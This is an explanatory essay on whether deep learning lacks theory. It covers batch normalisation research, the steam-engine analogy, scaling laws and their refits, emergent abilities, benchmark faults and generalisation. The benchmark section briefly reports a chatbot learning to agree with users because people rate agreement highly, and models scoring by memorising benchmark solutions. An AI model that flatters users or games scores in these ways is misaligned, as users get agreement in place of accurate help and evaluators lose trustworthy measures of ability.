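Networks usually train on a small batch of examples at a time. Suppose that, for a batch of four photographs, one number inside a network takes the values 3, 9, 11 and 17 just before a layer applies its fixed function. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 5. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, giving −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. It then multiplies the results by a parameter γ and adds a parameter β, both adjusted in training. If γ is 2 and β is 1, the network passes on −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. If γ is 5 and β is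 10, it recovers the original values, so the extra operation does not reduce what the network can represent.

If all the layer's parameters double, the four values become 6, 18, 22 and 34. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 10, so the normalised values are the same as before. The normalised values therefore depend on the parameters' proportions but not on their overall size. Each photograph's result also depends on the others in its batch. The 9 became −0.2 in this batch, but it would become −1.4 in a batch of 9, 15, 17 and 23. This makes training slightly random. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead, so the result for one photograph no longer depends on the other photographs.

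*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), which introduced the technique, blamed slow training on internal covariate shift, the movement in the mean and spread of a layer's inputs that forces the layer to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy expected the shift to do particular harm in networks that use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at an input of 0, but only about 0.0066 at an input of 5. If changes in the early layers push a value from 0 to 5, the learning signal that passes back through it becomes about 38 times weaker. Keeping the mean and spread steady should prevent this. As evidence, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit. With batch normalisation, the inputs drifted less and the network was more accurate, but the experiment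 could not show that the steadier inputs caused the higher accuracy.

Their main test used Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
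| Also 30 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The 14-fold speed-up that Ioffe and Szegedy announced belongs to the third row. Batch normalisation alone cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. The rest came after they raised the learning rate and made six other changes, such as shuffling the photographs more thoroughly and distorting them less. Batch normalisation made the higher learning rate possible, because at that rate the original network's parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them. But better shuffling alone added about 1% to the accuracy, and Ioffe and Szegedy did not include a network with the other changes but without batch normalisation, so the experiment does not show how much of the remaining sixfold gain each change produced.

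### Putting the shift back

Three years later, the noise experiment by Santurkar and colleagues cast doubt on this explanation. They compared three versions of an image classifier: a plain one without normalisation, one with batch normalisation, and one with noise added after each normalisation. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, so the inputs to each layer varied more than in the plain network. Yet the noisy network performed nearly as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the plain one. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so it was strong enough to matter.

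Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation could be defended by arguing that a layer is hurt by changes in its own best next step when the earlier layers move, rather than by changes in the mean and spread. Santurkar and colleagues measured this too. The idea can be shown in a network with two parameters, y = w₂w₁x. With the training point x = 1, y = 2 and both parameters at 1, the slope of the squared loss for w₂ is −2. Updating w₁ alone with a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 1.2 and changes the slope for w₂ to −1.92. The update to w₂ was calculated from the old value of w₁, and the difference of 0.08 between the slopes measures the shift. In real networks, batch normalisation left this kind of shift about the same or made it larger. In a 25-layer linear network, the plain version had almost no shift, while the normalised version trained far better even though its slopes before and after the update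 were nearly unrelated.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation helps by making the loss smoother. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss at one point, then uses it to take a step. The smoother the loss, the longer that step can be before the slope changes much. When they moved along the direction of the slope, it changed nearly 100 times less in the normalised network, especially early in training. This would explain why Ioffe and Szegedy could raise the learning rate so far.

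They also proved part of the claim. For one normalised layer whose outputs have standard deviation σ, and with γ and β held fixed, they showed that

(slope with normalisation)² ≤ (γ/σ)² × [(slope without it)² − A − B],

where A and B are never negative. The four photographs show where these terms come from. Adding 1 to all four values leaves the normalised values unchanged, so the loss can no longer slope in that direction, and A removes that part of the slope. Stretching the values further apart around their mean changes nothing either, and B removes that part. When γ equals σ, the slope can only stay the same or shrink. When γ is much larger than σ, the bound promises little. The theorem also compares two networks at a single moment and does not follow them through training.

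Santurkar and colleagues had stronger evidence against the original explanation than for their own. When they altered the shift directly, training hardly changed. For smoothness, they observed that smoother networks trained faster, which is the same kind of evidence that Ioffe and Szegedy had offered for stable inputs. They also tried other ways of normalising, such as dividing by the average absolute value. These smoothed the loss and improved training about as much as batch normalisation, although they left the inputs less stable than in a network without any normalisation. This further weakens the original explanation and gives some support to the new one. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the success of batch normalisation might be "somewhat serendipitous", and they thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft.

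### Where the explanation stands now

Jonas Kohler and colleagues, in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), suggested a different reason. Since the size of a layer's parameters no longer affects its normalised output, training can optimise their size and direction separately, which can be easier. Another technique, weight normalisation, supports this explanation because it also separates the two, without using the batch, and speeds up training in a similar way.

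Ioffe and Szegedy's algebra suggests a related effect, in which doubling the parameters halves the slopes, so a layer whose parameters have grown too large automatically takes smaller steps. In residual networks, each block adds its result to its input. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another explanation for these networks, that batch normalisation makes the blocks contribute little at the start, so a deep network begins training as if it were shallow.

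These accounts are compatible. Separating length from direction might be one reason the loss is smoother, and the account about blocks applies only to one family of networks. Nobody has yet combined them into an explanation that the field accepts. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) describes experiments to separate the effect of the normalising step from that of γ and β. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that normalisation works by controlling a network's capacity, roughly the variety of functions it can represent. *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models* (2026), published eleven years after the technique appeared, examines sudden jumps in the loss in linear models, the simplest setting available.

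Meanwhile, most language models have come to use layer normalisation or a close variant, which takes its averages over the numbers for a single example and so does not depend on the rest of the batch.

On this evidence, Rahimi and Recht were right about batch normalisation in 2017. The technique worked reliably, but nobody had properly tested the explanation for it, and the explanation failed when it was tested. This resembles alchemy more closely than plain ignorance does, since alchemists also attached false theories to recipes that worked. The false theory has been slow to disappear, and the 2023 paper on γ and β still describes internal covariate shift as "a known issue for deep neural nets". But researchers took only three years to run the decisive experiment, using ordinary tools and no grand theory.

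### Newcomen, Watt and Carnot

The history of the steam engine supports LeCun on the order of events.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1643 | Evangelista Torricelli demonstrates the pressure of the air |
| 1712 | Thomas Newcomen's engine pumps water out of an English coal mine |
| 1765 | James Watt conceives the separate condenser, which he patents in 1769 |
| 1824 | Sadi Carnot publishes a theory of the limits on all heat engines |
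| 1850–51 | Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson set out the laws of thermodynamics |

Carnot's theory came 112 years after Newcomen's engine and 59 years after Watt's idea. Deep learning has been the dominant method in AI only since about 2012, so by this standard its theory is not overdue. The timing varies more in LeCun's other examples. Johannes Kepler explained the telescope in 1611, about three years after it appeared. Alan Turing published a theory of general-purpose computation in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Boaz Barak, in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), likens cryptography before Claude Shannon's work to alchemy. Practice often comes before theory, but these examples don't establish how long a theory will take or whether one will come.

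In 2023, LeCun said on social media that people who think theory has magical properties are quick to dismiss "bona fide engineering and empirical science as alchemy". Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, objected in VentureBeat that earlier engineering rested on natural science, so engineers understood the mechanisms they were using.

This is half true of the steam engine. Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it with a jet of water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and air pressure pushed the piston down. Scientists had understood air pressure for decades, so existing science was enough to calculate the maximum force it could exert on the piston. For a piston 50 centimetres across, that was about 20,000 newtons, the weight of two tonnes.

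Gilbert's claim that the mechanisms were well understood is too strong. Engineers before Carnot could not have known how much more work they could get from a tonne of coal. Newcomen's engines turned about 1% of the heat into work. In its modern form, Carnot's theory gives the highest possible fraction as 1 − T₁/T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures of the cold and hot parts. For an engine working between 30°C and 100°C, this is about 19%. Engineers before Carnot also did not know what heat was. Many scientists believed it was a fluid, and Carnot himself still reasoned in those terms when he reached his correct result.

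His example of the dam, which engineers can plan at any size, is a better argument. Newcomen's successors could likewise calculate the force on a bigger piston from its area. Gilbert described large language models as "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate", and thought their properties had no well-understood parallel in the study of the mind. Belkin ran into this problem when an explanation that suited simpler models did not extend to language models. The same known physics applied to small and large engines, but deep learning has few equivalents beyond empirical formulas.

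Watt's own work only partly supports LeCun's argument. At the University of Glasgow, Watt was repairing a small model of a Newcomen engine that used so much steam it stopped after a few strokes. He measured where the steam went and found that most of it was reheating the cylinder after each jet of cold water, so he moved the condensing into a separate vessel to let the cylinder stay hot. Watt did this without any thermodynamics, as LeCun's argument requires. But he improved the engine by studying a small model and finding the cause of the waste, rather than by trying one design after another. This is very close to what Rahimi and Recht wanted from deep learning.

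### The remedies of 2018

In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, published in Science, Hutson reports that Rahimi and several collaborators presented examples of the problem and proposals for fixing it at a conference in Vancouver on 30 April 2018. One proposal was the ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Such a study would have settled how much of Ioffe and Szegedy's speed-up came from shuffling. Another was sliced analysis, which breaks a score down by type of case. Suppose a change raises the number of photographs a classifier gets right from 900 to 910 out of 1,000, but lowers it from 40 to 30 on the 50 taken at night. The overall score hides that loss, which could matter a great deal in a self-driving car.

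Recht wanted researchers to imitate physicists by reducing a puzzle to a "toy problem". Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind, also in Hutson's article, blamed the field's incentives, saying a paper was more likely to be published if it beat a benchmark than if it explained how the software worked. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," LeCun said. "Engineering is messy." He worried that moving too much effort from new techniques to understanding would slow innovation.

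*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* accepts methods that lack a theory but not careless evaluations. A researcher who runs many experiments and reports only the best result will find improvements that are not real. In Shazeer's short runs, loss varied by about 0.005 from run to run. With that much variation, the best of 20 useless changes, each tried once, would typically look about 0.009 better than the average. His gated layers led by far more than that, but many published gains are smaller relative to the noise. *Show Your Work* (2019) warns that some reported improvements come purely from more intensive hyperparameter tuning, and cites re-examinations that found supposedly superior methods no better than their rivals.

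Ablation studies did become common. Shazeer's comparison of gated layers has most of what the reformers asked for, but it doesn't explain why the layers work, which shows the limits of the remedy. Ablations are also harder to run on the largest models, which cost too much to retrain repeatedly with one part missing. Companies usually test changes on smaller models and trust that the results will carry over. Reporting seems to have lagged behind, since *Show Your Work* still had to ask for more than a single best score a year after the proposals in Vancouver.

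Toy problems became a large research area. Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *Position: A Critical Perspective on The Value in Studying Deep Learning Phenomena*, write that work on surprising behaviour has made up a significant portion of deep learning research in recent years. One of their examples is grokking, the delayed learning that Burda and Edwards found by accident. But Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that this work has been an efficient use of effort. They argue that in many prominent cases there is little evidence that the phenomenon occurs in real applications, and that researchers tend to invent a separate hypothesis for each one.

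Their objection applies to toy problems that nobody connects to anything larger. Watt's model engine was useful because full-sized engines wasted steam in the same way. Lyu and colleagues made such a connection, at least in part, by following their proof for a two-layer network with experiments on GPT-2.

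## The view that scale and measurement are enough

Computation has become a thousand times cheaper more than once. Some AI researchers conclude that the field needs more of it, and reliable ways to measure whether a change has helped, far more than it needs the explanations that Rahimi and Recht asked for. James Watt, by contrast, had to find out where his engine's heat was going, because he could not expect coal to become a thousand times cheaper.

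### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), made the case for computation in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His argument starts from the falling price of computation. If a dollar buys twice as much every two years, the gain over a three-year research project is less than threefold, so researchers do best to treat their computing power as fixed and add what they know about the problem. Over twenty years the gain is a thousandfold, and methods that can use the extra computation win.

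Chess is his first example. Many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations. The researchers who had favoured the human approach complained that people did not play chess that way. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, an American defence research agency, programs that used statistics and a lot of computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges or cylinders. Today's networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image.

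Sutton says that in each case researchers built their own knowledge into the system, which helped at first and pleased them. Then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from people who had scaled up search or learning instead.

His examples relied more on human knowledge than the essay suggests. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, also scored positions by rules that its builders had tuned with help from grandmasters. Convolution builds in the human observation that a cat looks the same in any part of a photograph. Go supports his argument best. The program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first studied human games, and a successor that started from the rules alone beat it by 100 games to 0.

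Sutton's essay warns against putting knowledge of chess or speech into a program. Rahimi wanted a different kind of knowledge, such as why gradient descent works. That is knowledge about a learning method, and Sutton wants researchers to look for learning methods. He does call the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is close to Lillicrap and Kording's doubt that any short account of a capable network exists. His argument therefore gives a reason to stop asking for simple accounts of trained models, but much less reason to stop asking why training works.

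### Loss and size

Sutton offered no numbers. Ten months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied some. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the parameters that encode vocabulary and word position. The training texts ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss on new text followed a simple formula in the number of parameters N:

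L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Multiplying the number of parameters, N, by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 16%, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The gains are small but predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend changing at the upper end of the range they tested.

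The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with narrower ones. Shazeer's best gated layer, from the same year, cut the loss by 2.6%. If the exponent of 0.076 applied to his models, which had a somewhat different task, an ordinary network with about 40% more parameters would have achieved the same gain. This is a small example of Sutton's point, but a layer that reaches the same loss with 29% fewer parameters is still worth having when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

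A formula like this partly answers Gilbert's complaint that AI engineers, unlike dam builders, cannot plan at a new size, because it lets them predict the loss at that size. They do not know why the formula holds, as Kaplan and colleagues admitted in a list of caveats. Theorists have proposed several reasons, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear.

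### Dividing a budget between size and text

Kaplan and colleagues also used their curves to recommend that developers with ten times the computing budget train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly as many as the smaller GPT-3.

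The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that size and text should grow at the same rate. One of their three methods was to fit a formula with a separate term for the number of training tokens, D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a text. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer who doubles the size of the network (N) has to halve the amount of text (D).

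To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. The formula gives the result they expected for each model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
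| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the network raises the loss by 0.03, and the extra text lowers it by 0.09. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability of 14.4%, compared with 13.6% at 1.99. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. People who think measurement is enough see this as an exemplary result, because a few hundred cheap experiments led to a better design at a scale where trial and error would have been ruinously expensive, and nobody needed to know why the loss follows powers of N and D.

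The same episode can also be used as evidence against them. For two years the largest models were several times too big for their compute budgets, and no theory existed that could have shown the mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the learning rate, which developers usually lower over the course of a run. Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same length and used losses from partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. Halfway through a long run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there. Later researchers have attributed part of the error to leaving vocabulary parameters out of the parameter count, N.

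The 2020 paper had contained a warning. Two of its formulas contradicted each other when extended far enough, because one predicted a lower loss than the slowly growing supply of text would allow. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days of computation (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), within a factor of ten, and thought that point was many orders of magnitude away. Chinchilla's training took about 6,800 petaflop-days. The contradiction depended on the slow growth of text, the part of the recipe that turned out to be mistaken.

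Developers no longer treat Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use will train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less per answer.

### Checking the fit

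In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit of the constants in the formula. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 runs from a chart in its paper, working out each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published constants fitted these points badly and implied an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 and its two other methods agreed with 20. DeepMind's paper also gave one key exponent as lying between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs.

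Some of the misfit came from rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the text penalty about 13% too high at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from a mistake that one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors later confirmed. The fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants. Rahimi had complained in 2017 about a procedure that stalls short of the minimum while everyone assumes it has finished. The same problem had now affected the law that people were using to plan the largest models.

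With the fit corrected, Besiroglu and colleagues got

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and an ideal ratio of about 20, so the recommendation survived. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found a further muddle, since the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15.2% from those that a standard formula gives for the same networks. The ratio stays near 20 whichever counts they use. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another reading of the chart, which puts the uncertainty in the exponent at more than forty times the published figure and leaves the main finding alone.

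The two formulas predict nearly the same loss for a model the size of Chinchilla, 1.94 with the original constants and 1.97 with the corrected ones. They differ more on how much improvement is left. The original constants put Chinchilla 0.25 above the floor, and the corrected ones put it 0.16 above. This difference matters to a company deciding whether to pay for a model a hundred times larger.

### How far the forecasts reach

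Recent tests of extrapolation have had mixed results. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a success with networks trained on particle physics data. The researchers fitted a scaling law to small runs, then trained five larger models, the biggest with 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The law predicted all five losses to within 1%. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports weaker results for language models. The Chinchilla formula matches DeepMind's runs well when fitted to all of them. It did worse when fitted only to the runs that used less computation and tested on those that used more, up to 50 times as much as any run in the fit, and its errors grew as that gap widened.

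*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) suggests a reason. It fitted the same kind of law several times, each time to a new set of 128 small runs. The fits agreed closely near the data but diverged beyond it, mainly because each gave a different estimate of the floor. The two Chinchilla formulas also disagree about the floor. Small models are far above it, so their results are a poor guide to where the floor is.

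Even a 1% difference in loss can matter, since 1% of Chinchilla's loss is about a third of the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. Still, few branches of engineering can forecast anything about a machine a hundred times larger than the last one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the general pattern described by scaling laws has held across six orders of magnitude in model size. It also says that these laws are regularities, not guarantees, and that they predict technical measures rather than usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 although the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

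### Nguyen's three kinds of rigour

Scaling laws are one example of rigour in AI. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind divides rigour into three kinds. Conceptual rigour means using clear terms. Hinton says that language models are intelligent and LeCun says that they are not as smart as a house cat, and Nguyen thinks the two disagree partly because they have different aspects of intelligence in mind. Epistemic rigour means establishing knowledge through reproducible results, predictions made in advance and explanations. Operational rigour means making sure that a system performs to a set standard by testing it, monitoring it and recording how it fails.

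In aeronautics, operational rigour depends on epistemic rigour, because engineers test aircraft against predictions from theory. In AI, Nguyen writes, operational rigour "substitutes for" prior understanding.

He gives two reasons why AI can work like this. The first is that researchers use the same scores to judge a system and to improve it, and can repeat the cycle as often as their budget allows. Medicine has also made progress with treatments that nobody fully understood, but doctors cannot test thousands of bad versions of a drug on patients to find a good one. The second is that AI researchers build the systems they study, so explanations always lag behind the newest systems. For example, by the time researchers had ruled out the first explanation of batch normalisation, language models were moving to a different kind of normalisation.

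Nguyen also points out that earlier approaches were easier to understand but had limits. In symbolic AI, programmers wrote explicit rules, and a person could follow every step of the resulting systems, but these failed outside narrow settings. Classical machine learning came with mathematical guarantees, but larger models did not reliably do better. Deep learning lacks much of this clarity but performs better. Its engineers can also make an opaque model more dependable without explaining it. For instance, they can have it pass a sum to a calculator, which makes the answer as reliable as the calculator if the model uses it correctly.

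If "substitutes" means "replaces completely", this seems to me only partly right as a description of how the field has worked since 2012, but Nguyen does not claim complete replacement. He thinks operational rigour dominates because of the current approach, and that this may not last. He wants more of the other two kinds of rigour, and he makes an exception for alignment, which he thinks does require understanding. Even for ordinary purposes, whether testing can take the place of understanding depends on how closely what people measure tracks what they want.

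### Sudden abilities

Kaplan and colleagues had worried in 2020 that a smoothly falling loss might hide changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth does not show which inventions are behind it. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones abruptly did well. They called such abilities emergent. If these jumps are real, a company can predict its next model's loss to within 1% without knowing that the model will be able to write working malware, for example.

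Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument. Suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model's chance of getting each digit right is p, and errors in different digits are independent, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰.

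| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model whose accuracy on single digits improves steadily seems to learn nothing as that accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, then to improve suddenly between 80% and 99%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a pass mark has the same effect, using a hidden score that rises linearly with the logarithm of model size. If the score rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in size and the pass mark is 50, a model that scores 49 fails and one 30% larger passes. When Schaeffer and his co-authors plotted results on measures that give partial credit, most of the jumps became slopes.

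Several later findings are hard to reconcile with this explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark for models saved at many points during training. Besides accuracy, the researchers used two measures that give partial credit, one of which was the probability the model assigned to the right option. All three measures improved sharply once the training loss fell below a certain value. This partly supports the view that scale is enough, because loss is the quantity its proponents can forecast. But researchers cannot tell where the threshold lies until someone has trained a model that crosses it.

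*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still showed a jump under a different measure, including modular arithmetic (sums on a clock face) and translation from French to English. It also questions how Schaeffer and his co-authors decided what counted as a jump. Their score divides the total rise by the median step from one model to the next. Four models that get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a total rise of 85 points and a median step of 10, which gives a score of 8.5. This is below the cut-off, even though the last step is 70 points.

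In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add, changing only the random seed, which determines, for example, the starting values of the parameters. They then tested the models on numbers of unfamiliar length. The results fell into two clusters, which remained when the researchers used a measure with no pass mark, the model's worst loss on any token of the answer. In this setting, more scale may mainly raise the odds that a run ends up in the better-performing cluster. A developer who can do only one large run would see a sudden jump or no jump, depending partly on luck, and no formula based on size alone could predict which.

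These experiments used small models or particular exams, so they do not show that jumps are common in the largest systems. The scoring argument probably explains a good share of Wei's original list. But the abrupt measure is often the one that matters, because nine correct digits out of ten are no use to someone who relies on a model to transfer money. To forecast results on that measure, a developer needs to have chosen the right smooth measure in advance, for an ability that no one may have thought of yet.

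### Forecasting scores on ordinary tasks

Even without sudden jumps, task scores follow the loss only loosely. Chinchilla had a lower predicted loss than Gopher and a much better average on MMLU, but it scored 32% on the college mathematics questions to Gopher's 37%. That difference could be chance, since there were only about 100 questions. Stronger evidence comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), who re-examined published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

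Forecasts of a model's performance are more accurate when the smaller models they are based on are closer to it in computation. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports forecasts of how often a large model would solve a problem on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful, with errors of around 10%, when at least one of the smaller models used at least a hundredth of the large model's computation. They became unreliable when all the smaller models used less than that.

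Lourie and colleagues later joined a project to improve such forecasts. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of other models to predict how accuracy would develop, an approach Sutton might have preferred to looking for a formula. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves. This improvement is consistent with the view that measurement is enough, but it is hard to explain why the network predicts that one task will improve and another will stall, which is the kind of result that critics of that view worry about.

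### When the benchmark is wrong

This view assumes that benchmark scores measure what people think they measure. Nguyen credits benchmarks with much of the progress but lists several ways they fail. The questions may have been in the model's training data. The model may have learned a shortcut, like the image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Developers who train towards a score can raise it without improving the ability it is meant to measure, as when a chatbot learns to agree with its users because people rate agreement highly. Small changes in the choice of tasks can also reorder a ranking.

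Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software and runs tests on its repairs. OpenAI put this version together in 2024, after software developers had screened out unsuitable problems, and its scores became some of the most quoted in the industry. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems.

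The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only the original programmers' repair, a model that remembers that repair passes, while a model that works out a different correct one fails. Near the top of the table, where companies were competing over a point or two, a higher score could therefore reflect either better programming ability or more memorized repairs.

Defenders of measurement can fairly answer that OpenAI found these faults by checking, without any theory of deep learning, just as Epoch found and corrected the bad questions in FrontierMath. But OpenAI's checking came late, after models had solved most of the solvable problems and the remaining failures looked odd. It also depended on people who could read a rejected repair and see that it was correct, and few people can judge answers to the hardest mathematics problems that way.

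## The view that generalisation is no longer a mystery

Large networks score well on new questions, even though they have enough parameters to simply memorise their training data. Many researchers regard this ability to generalise as a central puzzle of deep learning, but Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues that statisticians had most of the answer decades ago.

### What the textbooks expected

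Suppose ten noisy measurements lie near a gentle curve. A straight line has two parameters and cannot bend to follow the curve. A cubic polynomial has four and follows the curve while ignoring most of the noise. A degree-nine polynomial has ten, so it can fit all ten points exactly, including their noise, but it usually swings far from the curve between them. As the number of parameters grows, the error on new data falls and then rises, tracing a U. Statisticians call the rise overfitting. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

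Theorists had formal versions of this rule. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how well a family of models can match labels assigned by coin toss. It is 0 for a family with a single member and 1 for a family that can match every possible set of labels. The test error, as a fraction, is at most the sum of the training error, twice this number and a small correction. For a family that can match every set of labels, this limit is at least 2, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

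### Networks that memorised random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that working image classifiers belong to such a family. (Ben Recht, who helped write the alchemy speech a year later, was one of them.) They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship. Then they trained ordinary networks on the relabelled photographs without changing any settings.

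| Network | Parameters | Labels | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | real | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Inception had 33 parameters for every photograph and learned every random label, taking only a small multiple of the usual training time. It did no better than chance on new photographs, since random labels have no pattern to learn. The same network could also have memorised the real labels, yet when trained on them it classified most new photographs correctly. A larger Inception network memorised 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs.

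The usual explanation for good generalisation was regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against memorising, such as a penalty on large parameters. Zhang and colleagues had switched these measures off in the runs above. Switching on random cropping and the penalty raised Inception's accuracy on new photographs to about 89%, a useful gain but only a small part of its total improvement over chance.

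The fully connected network had slightly more parameters than Inception and fitted the real labels equally well, but it got nearly half the new photographs wrong. The architecture evidently affects which of the many perfect fits training reaches, and the number of parameters does not capture this effect. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

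### Error that falls twice

Belkin and colleagues studied how the U-shaped error curve changes when a model keeps growing. They used random features, the technique for which Rahimi and Recht won their prize, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could just fit all its training data but could not classify new digits at all. With still more features, the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

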